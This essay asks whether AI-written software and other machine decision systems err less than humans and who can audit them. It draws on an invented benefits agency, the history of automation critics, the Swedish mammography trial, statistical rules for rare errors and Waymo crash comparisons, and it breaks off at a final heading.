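# Whether machine-generated systems will make fewer errors than people, and who will be able to audit them

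## What machine-generated systems are, and the two questions about them

A machine-generated system is a system whose code, rules or proofs came mostly from artificial intelligence (AI), with people supplying the request and perhaps some corrections. Software is the most familiar case. The AI is typically a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text, including program code, in answer to a request in ordinary language. People who rely on such a system will want to know how often it goes wrong compared with the people or older software it replaces, and who, apart from the maker, could discover an error and get the result changed. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the other.

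### One claim, decided three ways

In an invented example, a benefits agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year. Its staff get 4% of the claims wrong. A system of 500,000 lines of code, which AI wrote and keeps revising, gets 1% wrong.

A caseworker who refuses a claim has read the file and reasoned about how the regulation applies to it. The claimant can ask her why she refused, though her answer may be poor or made up afterwards.

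Now suppose the agency had bought ordinary software twenty years ago. Nobody reads the file any more, and the refusal follows from conditions in the code. Still, a programmer once had to read the regulation and decide what "household income" covers. With AI-written software, even that step can be skipped. An official asks for a program that applies the regulation, and the model writes code that counts a lodger's rent as income, although no person ever considered lodgers. A programmer who blogs as Natalie regards this as the central loss, because people come to understand a program's logic largely by writing it.

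A machine-generated system does not have to use AI to make decisions. AI can write ordinary code that returns the same result every time it processes the same claim. Conversely, if people write a program that sends each claim to a language model for a verdict, the program uses AI but is not machine-generated.

An *error* is an output that is wrong by a standard that someone fixed before seeing the output. The standard must be fixed beforehand because an agency could otherwise choose whichever reading of the regulation its system had applied. A *defect* is a flaw in a system that can cause errors, even if it has not yet done so. The *error rate* is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in which an error was possible. In the example, it is 4% for the staff (40,000 in 1,000,000) and 1% for the system (10,000 in 1,000,000). The *human baseline*, 4% in this example, is the error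 rate of the people, or of the human-made system, with which one compares a machine.

A *common fault* is one defect that causes many errors because every case passes through the same system. If the code rejected 29 February as a date of birth, it would refuse roughly 680 of the million claimants (one birthday in 1,461, if birthdays fall evenly). Several hundred caseworkers would be very unlikely to all make that mistake.

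An *audit* is an examination of a system, by someone other than its maker, that could find the system wrong. To *challenge* a decision is to dispute that particular decision before someone with the power to reverse it. If a defect makes an agency's system refuse claimants born on a leap day, one of them may win her challenge and get her money while the defect remains and the agency goes on refusing the others. An auditor may find the defect but have no power to pay any of them.

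### Why compilers are an imperfect precedent

People already depend on machine instructions that almost nobody reads. A program called a compiler produces them from code that programmers write in languages such as C or Java. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at the software-security firm Trail of Bits describes repeatedly hearing AI coding tools compared to compilers at an invitation-only AI engineering meeting in New York. According to the argument he heard, some established programmers resisted C forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly language, a notation close to machine instructions. They lost that dispute, the argument went, and people who still want to read AI-written code will lose theirs.

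Engineers answer that a compiler changes a program's form but keeps its meaning. Addition in the source code is still addition in the machine instructions. If it isn't, programmers can agree that the compiler has a bug, because the language has a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must do that is separate from the code that does it. For a few compilers, people have even proved that the translation is correct. A language model starts from a much less precise request. "Add error handling to this function" could mean catching exceptions, checking the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log, and the model may choose differently each time.

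Much of the argument has been about that last point, the variability, which is probably the less important half. As the essay *But LLMs are not deterministic!* objects, engineers have always built things by combining unreliable parts. A program also stops varying once a model has written it. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* places the gap in the request instead. The Java language specification gives programmers 892 pages of assurances, whereas a request to a model has no defined meaning, so when the code disappoints, there is no bug in the tool to fix. This seems the better diagnosis, because even if a model returned identical code for identical requests, the code would still rest on a guess about what the request meant.

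Trail of Bits tried to remove the ambiguity by asking three leading models of late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) to translate an exact input, a tiny C function that adds one to a whole number, into Python. All three returned the obvious Python function. But C stores such numbers in a fixed amount of space and leaves undefined what happens when the sum no longer fits, while Python lets the number grow. None of the models pointed out this difference. This is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because C's definition permits any behaviour in that situation, so a larger number breaks no rule. However, the original developer may have relied on what one particular compiler did, and no translator, human or machine, could learn that from the source code. The engineer concedes that an exact translation is impossible without knowing what the developer expected.

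The same engineer gives a second, more revealing example involving Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for code copied from one project into another. It crashed for a user, who asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, a pattern that can exhaust memory in Python, and wrote a detailed bug report and a rewrite. The rewrite stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. The real cause was outside the function. The user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and the computer's file system treated those names as identical.

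One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, and the engineer gave no measurements of either error rate to support the remark that models are "not even close" to a human one. The case is useful because it shows how the mistake was found. The engineer, who had written the function in question, read Claude's diagnosis and found it plausible. Running the tool and its tests exposed the mistake because someone had specified the correct output in advance.

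Compilers were not trustworthy at first. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* recalls that early compilers had bugs, each vendor's version had its own quirks, and programmers read the assembly code to learn why a program had failed. Language standards and specifications came later, because programmers needed the same program to run on different machines. An optimist can fairly argue that AI-written code is now where compilers once were, but its specifications would be less reusable. A single definition of C serves every program in C, and generations of programmers have tested compilers against it. Someone would have to write separate definitions of what the benefits system and the tax office's system must do.

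Language models can now write compilers too. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) describes a compiler of about 100,000 lines, a fifth the size of the invented benefits system. It handled correct C well, and the programs it produced worked on his small test cases, but it did very poorly at detecting incorrect C. At least one of its optimisations, steps meant to make a program run faster, appeared to do nothing, although the source contained code for it. Someone checking the source against a list of features might well have marked that optimisation as present.

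The share of all new software that models now write is harder to measure than the size of one project. A company that states this share for its own code is reporting on itself and has to choose what to count. It might count every line a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool, or only the lines that reached the finished product, and it might or might not subtract what people later rewrote. Two companies' percentages are comparable only if they made the same choices. The percentage also doesn't measure how much of the code a person read before it went into use.

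### Wiener, Samuel and Weizenbaum

The worry that machines will work faster than people can examine them predates this software. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished, when criticism is no longer useful. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but machines work much faster than people over a limited range of tasks. He argued that to avoid disaster, human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

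Wiener's evidence was a checkers program. It adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position by reviewing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought that such methods leave both the designer and the operator without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. An off switch is not enough either. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. The owner of an automatic bottle factory could stop it at any moment, but he might still go bankrupt because he learned six months too late that he should have.

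Later accounts of lost human control describe much more extreme forms of this problem, but the benefits agency already faces a milder one. During a three-month audit, its system decides another 250,000 claims. If AI revises the code in that time, the auditors will have examined a program that is no longer in use.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the company whose checkers machines Wiener had used as his example, replied the same year. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reprints lines in which Samuel insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in." Wiener had already rejected that last claim at the start of his article. More importantly, Wiener's argument about timing does not require a machine with a will, since the bottle factory has none.

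Samuel's principle describes a compiler rather well, since a programmer put in whatever the finished program means, but it fits a language model badly. An official may give the model a few pages of instructions and receive 500,000 lines of code, and many of the choices in those lines did not come from her instructions. It is true that the training data put them there, but that does not help an auditor who needs to know why the code counts a lodger's rent.

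Samuel (1981) had not softened his position two decades later. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, judged the fears largely unjustified, and complained that people blamed computers for human failings. Given the record up to then, he had a reasonable case that computers had done much more good than harm. But Wiener's article was about whether anyone could tell in time when they were doing harm.

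Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disputed a different part of Samuel's view, that a computer's failings always lead back to some person. He wrote in 1972 that no human was any longer responsible for the machine's output, which left "no basis on which one can challenge" it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) explained how this happens. Large systems grow by piecemeal change until they have no author in any useful sense. Their users must then either redo the work by hand or accept the result uncritically, and most accept it.

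Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that people should never let computers make judicial or psychiatric decisions. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, highlights one of his reasons, that large AI programs are incomprehensible. It adds a later example: someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his view that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of very robust theories. This gives some hope for auditing the benefits agency's system, which is supposed to model a regulation. An auditor who knows the regulation can at least look for each clause in the code.

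### Why a low error rate does not answer the question of audit

Weizenbaum allowed that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in courts or clinics, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." Even a reader who rejects "always and necessarily" can see that he separated two questions. How often a system errs is a fact about its outputs, while whether it can be audited depends on who has access to it and how much of it they can understand.

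The invented agency can have accuracy without auditability, or the reverse. Its 500,000-line system is wrong in 1% of claims, and there may be nobody outside the firm that supplied it who could say which claims those are, or why. Suppose the agency replaced it with a rule short enough to fit on a postcard that pays everyone whose declared income is below a certain line. The regulation has exceptions for disability, dependants and much else, so the rule might be wrong in 10% of claims. Yet any claimant could read it in a minute and show exactly how it had got her claim wrong.

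The two questions also take different work to answer. To estimate the error rate, the agency can have experienced staff decide a sample of claims themselves and compare their decisions with the system's, without reading the code. They would learn how often the system errs, but perhaps not why. An auditor who reads the code might find the leap-day defect in an afternoon but not know how many claimants were born on 29 February.

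The two questions are not fully independent. Measuring an error rate requires someone who can recognise a wrong decision, so if nobody could examine a system's decisions at all, its error rate would be unknown, however low it was. Audits that lead to repairs should also lower the error rate over time.

Anyone who calls a system "open to audit" also has to say who could audit it. Rosenberg pointed out that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day and baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. In the benefits agency, the supplier's engineers, a court's expert and a refused claimant could each examine different things, and the claimant could probably examine the least.

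## Defining an error and choosing the human baseline

In the invented benefits agency, staff decide 4% of claims wrongly and the machine-generated system decides 1% wrongly. All other figures for the agency below are also invented. Each percentage depends on choices that someone made before counting errors. The system's supplier and the caseworkers' union could make different choices and honestly report different percentages.

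### What counts as wrong, and who establishes the truth

An agency has to decide whether awarding a claimant £411 a month is an error when the regulation entitles her to £412. It also has to decide whether to count a correct award that arrives eight months late, or a refusal that fits the papers in the file but is wrong in fact because a landlord never returned a form. If the agency ignores delay, its comparison of the machine with human staff will leave out the machine's ability to decide in a second. The legal scholar Andrew Woods makes a similar point in *Robophobia* with a self-driving car that is safer than human drivers but travels at five miles an hour. Nobody would use it, so safety can't be the only measure.

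Someone must then establish what the right answer was. Suppose senior staff decide a sample of claims again, each claim can only be granted or refused, and these reviewers are themselves wrong 2% of the time, at random. They will mark some correct decisions as errors and miss some real errors. If the staff's true error rate is 4% and the machine's is 1%, the measured rates will be about 5.8% (0.04 × 0.98 + 0.96 × 0.02) and 3.0% (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02), so a fourfold advantage will look like a twofold one. The comparison will be biased further against the machine if the reviewers trained in the same office as the staff and share a misreading of the regulation, because they will approve the staff's mistake and mark the machine wrong wherever it applied the regulation correctly.

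In medicine, a patient's later diagnosis sometimes helps show whether a reading was wrong. Doctors call a breast cancer an interval cancer if they diagnose it after a radiologist has cleared the woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) but before her next screening is due. The diagnosis doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the image, but it doesn't always mean the radiologist misread it, since the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, collected the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two experienced radiologists sorted them into true negatives, images with minimal signs, and false negatives, meaning cancers that the first readers should have caught. Their sorting did depend on opinion, formed with hindsight because every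 woman in the study had gone on to develop cancer.

### Which people, and which cases

The staff's 4% error rate is an average. The agency's best team might get only 0.8% wrong, which is lower than the machine's rate, and ordinary staff might get 2% wrong if they used a simple program that flags missing documents. Woods says that the question to ask about any machine is "What is the alternative?" The best team cannot decide a million claims, so the agency cannot get that team's error rate on all of them, but it could buy the flagging program. Staff who use the program are therefore probably the fairest baseline, provided the agency would spend as much on them as on the machine. The best team's rate is still worth knowing because it gives some idea of how many errors are avoidable.

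A fair comparison also has to use the same cases for the machine and the staff. Suppose 800,000 of the million claims are easy and staff get 1% of them wrong, while 200,000 are hard and staff get 16% wrong. The staff then make 8,000 errors on the easy claims and 32,000 on the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 4%. If the machine handles only the easy claims and gets 1% wrong, it is exactly as accurate as the staff on those claims, even though a company could truthfully report error rates of 1% for the machine and 4% for the staff.

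Some of Woods's own evidence has this weakness. He compares Tesla's reported rate of one crash per 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on to a rate of one per 492,000 miles for American driving in general, and concludes that the Teslas crash seven times less often. But drivers tend to use these features on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving, and a person was still at the wheel. The features may account for some of the sevenfold difference, but these two figures are not enough to tell how much.

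Psychologists had a better design long before. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician who thinks over the facts about a person predicts better than a formula that combines the same facts by a fixed rule. Grove and Meehl compared the two methods across 136 studies and found that the formula almost always predicted at least as well (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

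Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies on human health and behaviour in a meta-analysis. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl's earlier count suggests that most of the other studies were near-ties and that clinicians clearly won in only a few.

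An average gain in accuracy is hard to convert into errors avoided. If "10% more accurate" means 10% more correct predictions, a rise from 60% to 66% removes 15% of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 99% removes 90% of them. The design also tests how well people combine facts, but not how well they gather them. A caseworker can phone a landlord who never returned a form, but if the agency gives the caseworker and the system the same completed files, the results won't reflect that advantage.

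### The Swedish mammography trial

A more recent comparison, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, got both the cases and the baseline right. Its organisers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, which is standard practice, or with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

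MASAI assigned women to two groups at random, so the groups differed only by chance. The baseline was the double reading that the programme would otherwise have used, which is a more demanding standard than an average radiologist working alone. Radiologists read every image in both groups, so the results compare two ways of organising their work and cannot show how the software would perform by itself.

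The latest results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93 in groups of about 53,000. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise with AI support.

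The investigators aimed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and agreed beforehand to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% higher, just within that margin. To show that AI support was better, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would have had to lie below 1. The medical news site ecancer nevertheless reported, in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That may be true, but interval cancers are too rare for even a trial of this size to establish it.

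The trial did find a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of that rise came from finding more cancers at screening. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, those extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

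Some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of them would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, although the panel inferred the benefit from the type of tumour rather than from a count of women who avoided harm.

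The figures also come from one version of the software, 1.7. When researchers later ran a newer version on past mammograms, it gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. That looks like an improvement, but nobody has repeated the trial with the new version. The benefits agency would have the same problem every time AI revised its code.

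MASAI tested an AI that reads images and did not address who wrote its code, and Grove and colleagues compared clinicians with statistical methods from before 2000. Neither study is evidence of how often machine-generated systems err, but both are useful here as models of a fair comparison.

### Weighting errors by harm

According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a false alarm in screening leads to anxiety and sometimes to needless invasive procedures. A missed cancer can kill. In MASAI, about 15 healthy women per 1,000 had a false alarm in each group, and fewer than two per 1,000 had an interval cancer. Adding the two kinds of error together would give about 17 per 1,000 in both groups, and the trial would seem to have found no difference between them. Gommers and colleagues therefore report the two kinds separately.

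With AI support, there were fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger or more advanced ones (38 against 48), and fewer of the generally more aggressive types (43 against 59). But the same tumour can appear in all three counts, and the researchers present the differences only as description.

The agency could try to put its errors on a single scale. Suppose the staff's 40,000 errors consist of 2,000 wrongful refusals and 38,000 overpayments, while the machine's 10,000 consist of 9,500 wrongful refusals and 500 overpayments. If a refusal counts as *w* times as bad as an overpayment, the staff's total harm is 2,000*w* + 38,000 and the machine's is 9,500*w* + 500, which are equal when *w* is 5. Anyone who thinks leaving a family without money is more than five times as bad as paying someone too much should prefer the staff, even though they make four times as many errors.

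The right value of *w* depends on a judgement about what the benefit is for, so statistics alone can't determine it. The agency should set it before seeing the results, for the same reason that it defines an error beforehand. A single total can still hide who is harmed. Woods accepts that people might reasonably reject self-driving cars that reduced deaths overall but increased them for one part of the population.

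### What an average of 1% can hide

So far the machine's 1% has meant about 10,000 errors every year, scattered among the claims. A very different machine could have the same average. Suppose it has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a single fault that spoils every claim, and otherwise makes no errors. Its expected number of errors is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 a year. On average, both machines make 30,000 fewer errors a year than the staff, who make 40,000.

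The average doesn't show the difference because it depends only on the size of a failure multiplied by its probability. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically strays from the average, does show it. For *n* claims, each with probability *p* of being wrong, it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors on any two claims. This correlation is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all claims go wrong together. With *n* = 1,000,000 and *p* = 0.01, independent errors give a standard deviation of about 100 errors a year, and the common fault gives about 99,500. Real faults would seldom affect every claim, but even a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation to about 3,150.

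How errors are spread across years matters because the agency cannot always repair them equally well. Suppose it can correct 50,000 wrong decisions a year and everyone affected complains. It can then correct every error made by the staff or the steady machine, but in the year of the common fault it will leave 950,000 people with a wrong decision. Averaged over a century, that is 9,500 uncorrected errors a year, compared with none for the staff, despite their 4% error rate.

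The record is also misleading. The chance that the fault does not occur in ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. Most agencies that bought this machine would see no errors in a decade and would reasonably conclude that it was better than the steady machine.

### Whether a machine should meet a higher standard

Woods believes that people already demand too much of machines. He observes that about forty thousand people a year die on American roads with little public notice, while a single death involving a self-driving car makes international news. In a survey he cites, judges assigned more responsibility to an autonomous vehicle than to a human-driven one for the same conduct. Amazon abandoned a recruiting program that favoured men, and Woods found nothing in the press coverage to suggest it was worse than the human process.

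Experiments support part of this. *A Cloudy Future*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports nine studies by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people cared much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a nearly perfect one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one. They therefore tended to choose the forecaster that seemed most likely to be exactly right, often a person, even when an algorithm did better on average.

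That is a poor reason to keep a caseworker who makes four times as many errors, and Woods is right to object to it. A better reason is the fear that an algorithm will repeat the same fault across many cases. Woods concedes that one bad algorithm, applied to millions of decisions, does more damage than one bad human decision-maker, and that a higher standard might make sense where people lack information about an algorithm's performance. Both conditions may well apply to the benefits agency.

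A claimant whom one caseworker wrongly refused may be able to apply again and get another caseworker. If the two err independently, 0.04 × 0.04 of claims, or 1,600 in a million, are wrongly refused twice. Ordinary code gives the same answer to the same claim, so all 10,000 of the machine's errors are repeated. The machine therefore wrongly refuses a quarter as many people on the first application but more than six times as many on both. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people who get a bad outcome from every decision-maker by the share expected if the failures were independent. The result is 1 for two independent caseworkers and 100 (1% divided by 0.01%) for the same program run twice.

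Human errors are not independent, though. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) emphasize this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which defends the use of one algorithm across a whole field, mainly in hiring. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so a candidate may meet the same prejudice at every firm. A mistaken memo from head office could likewise mislead every caseworker in the agency. In the example, the machine is better on this count as well once a second caseworker repeats the first one's mistake more than 25% of the time, because staff then make the wrong decision twice for more than 10,000 people.

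Hedden and Raghavan's other main reply works less well for benefits. Critics say that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates will go without one however firms choose. But a benefits agency has no fixed number of awards. When it wrongly refuses a claimant, nobody else receives her money, so a fault that refuses more people leaves more people without benefits.

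*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a sudden failure, and even if it is more accurate for each user separately. In hiring, this happens because several independent judges have more information between them than one. The objection is weaker for the agency's system, because a single caseworker decided each claim before the system was introduced.

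Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, and Woods notes that an underperforming machine can be modified in ways that a judge cannot. Both advantages depend on someone checking the results before the damage is done.

It seems fair to hold the machine to the same average error rate as the staff and to set a separate limit on how many claims it may get wrong at once. The agency might run each new version on 10,000 claims and have staff check a sample of them before that version decides the rest. If the common fault appeared in that first batch, it would spoil 10,000 claims instead of 1,000,000, and the expected number of errors would fall from 10,000 a year to 100. The check would miss a fault that first appeared later, such as one triggered by the date 29 February.

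## How much evidence shows that a rare error is rarer

To confirm that the invented benefits agency's machine errs less than its staff, reviewers would have to check about 420 claims from each. (All the agency's figures below are invented too.) If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of cases needed on each side is

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

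The 7.85 comes from two conventions, 5% significance and 80% power. If the rates are equal, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time. If they are *p*₁ and *p*₂, it should detect the difference 80% of the time. For 1% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 421. Reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time would make the difference harder to detect and raise that number to about 790.

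Comparing rates of rare errors takes far more cases. Suppose the gravest error is to record a living claimant as dead, which stops all her payments, and that staff make it once in 100,000 claims and the machine once in 1,000,000. The formula then gives about 1.07 million claims each for staff and machine, more than the agency decides in a year, and the result would rest on about eleven staff errors and one machine error. The formula assumes that such counts follow a bell curve, which is a crude approximation when one of them is about 1, but it does little harm here because an exact test on the same number of claims has about 79% power. Recognising the errors is harder. Reviewers with a 2% error rate would raise about 20,000 false alarms per million claims, so the agency would have to count errors that surface without review, as when a claimant rings to say that she is alive.

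### The rule of three

A new system may not have made any grave errors yet. If each case has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of *n* cases in a row without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if *n* claims contain no grave error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 such claims, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000,000, the agency would need 3,000,000 claims without a grave error, or three years' work. A single grave error in that time would raise the bound to about 4.74/*n* and lengthen the wait to nearly five years.

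Machines with error rates below the limit often fail this test. A machine whose true error rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of completing the required cases without an error, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a machine's error rate is above the limit.

The rule also assumes that cases fail independently. Suppose the machine with a 1-in-100 chance each year of getting every claim wrong runs for ten years without an error. Applying the rule to its 10 million claims would put its error rate below 3 in 10 million, but the average is 1%. Only the ten years are independent cases, and ten years without an error are consistent with a yearly chance of failure of up to about 26%.

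### Failure rates that no test can reach

Some safety-critical systems must meet much stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in 2011 that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. By the rule of three, testing such a requirement takes 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still need 34 years.

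Littlewood and Strigini mainly objected that engineers might build software that meets such a requirement but would usually be unable to show that they had. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, came to the same view in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two possible solutions. One was to use reliability growth models, which project a program's future failure rate from how its failures become rarer as programmers fix defects. They found that these models still require too much testing.

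Engineers can also try to avoid this testing by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption. To check it directly, engineers would have to observe how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. If both teams misread the same sentence of the specification, the true rate of joint failure could be thousands of times higher than the calculated one.

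Standards bodies have accepted some of this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". The benefits agency can accept modest levels for most errors, but for the gravest ones it may need other kinds of evidence, including proof.

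### Waymo's record

Road deaths lie between these extremes. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their answer as 275 million miles without a death, which matches the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths than people do would take over ten billion miles.

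Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has come closest to such distances. When the company was selling 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that 300 million miles would take about 23 years at five miles a ride. But the fleet grew. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and now reports 271.3 million through June 2026. The record shows how evidence about a rare error accumulates, regardless of who or what wrote the cars' software.

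The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. It sorted crashes into eleven types and compared them with police-reported crashes by human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

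Waymo applies the same methods to its newer data. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had about 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury, while average human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the counts are about 3 and 58. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for 3 crashes is roughly 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction between 85% and 99%. Kalra and Paddock's enormous distances are not needed here because injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is very large.

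Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta cars could be worse than people.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It appeared in July 2026 as a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Self-driving companies had to report even the lightest contact to the federal regulator, while many human drivers never report their crashes. The researchers reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents. To avoid the mismatch in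 reporting, they read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

The comparison included 64 crashes in about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. The crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and the rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32). Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, by 3%, but only two of the crashes happened there.

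These intervals account for chance in the crash counts but not for uncertainty about the human benchmark, which may matter more. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues used police records for the whole urban area and dropped minor Waymo crashes instead. The two methods still yield nearly the same overall reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, which is reassuring. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%.

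Some of the benefit comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied cars. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. The result also holds against newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars of the latest generation.

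Zipper's (2026) *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* is more sceptical than these figures seem to warrant, at least for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. But The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that Waymo's analyses would be more credible if outsiders did them, which is a fair complaint. The IIHS study has since partly addressed this, though it still took the mileage from Waymo. The other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

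A crash is also not necessarily the car's error. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But the article also describes a routing error that sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. The Waymo stopped in a traffic lane, and two other vehicles collided as one tried to get around it.

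### What the record cannot yet say about deaths

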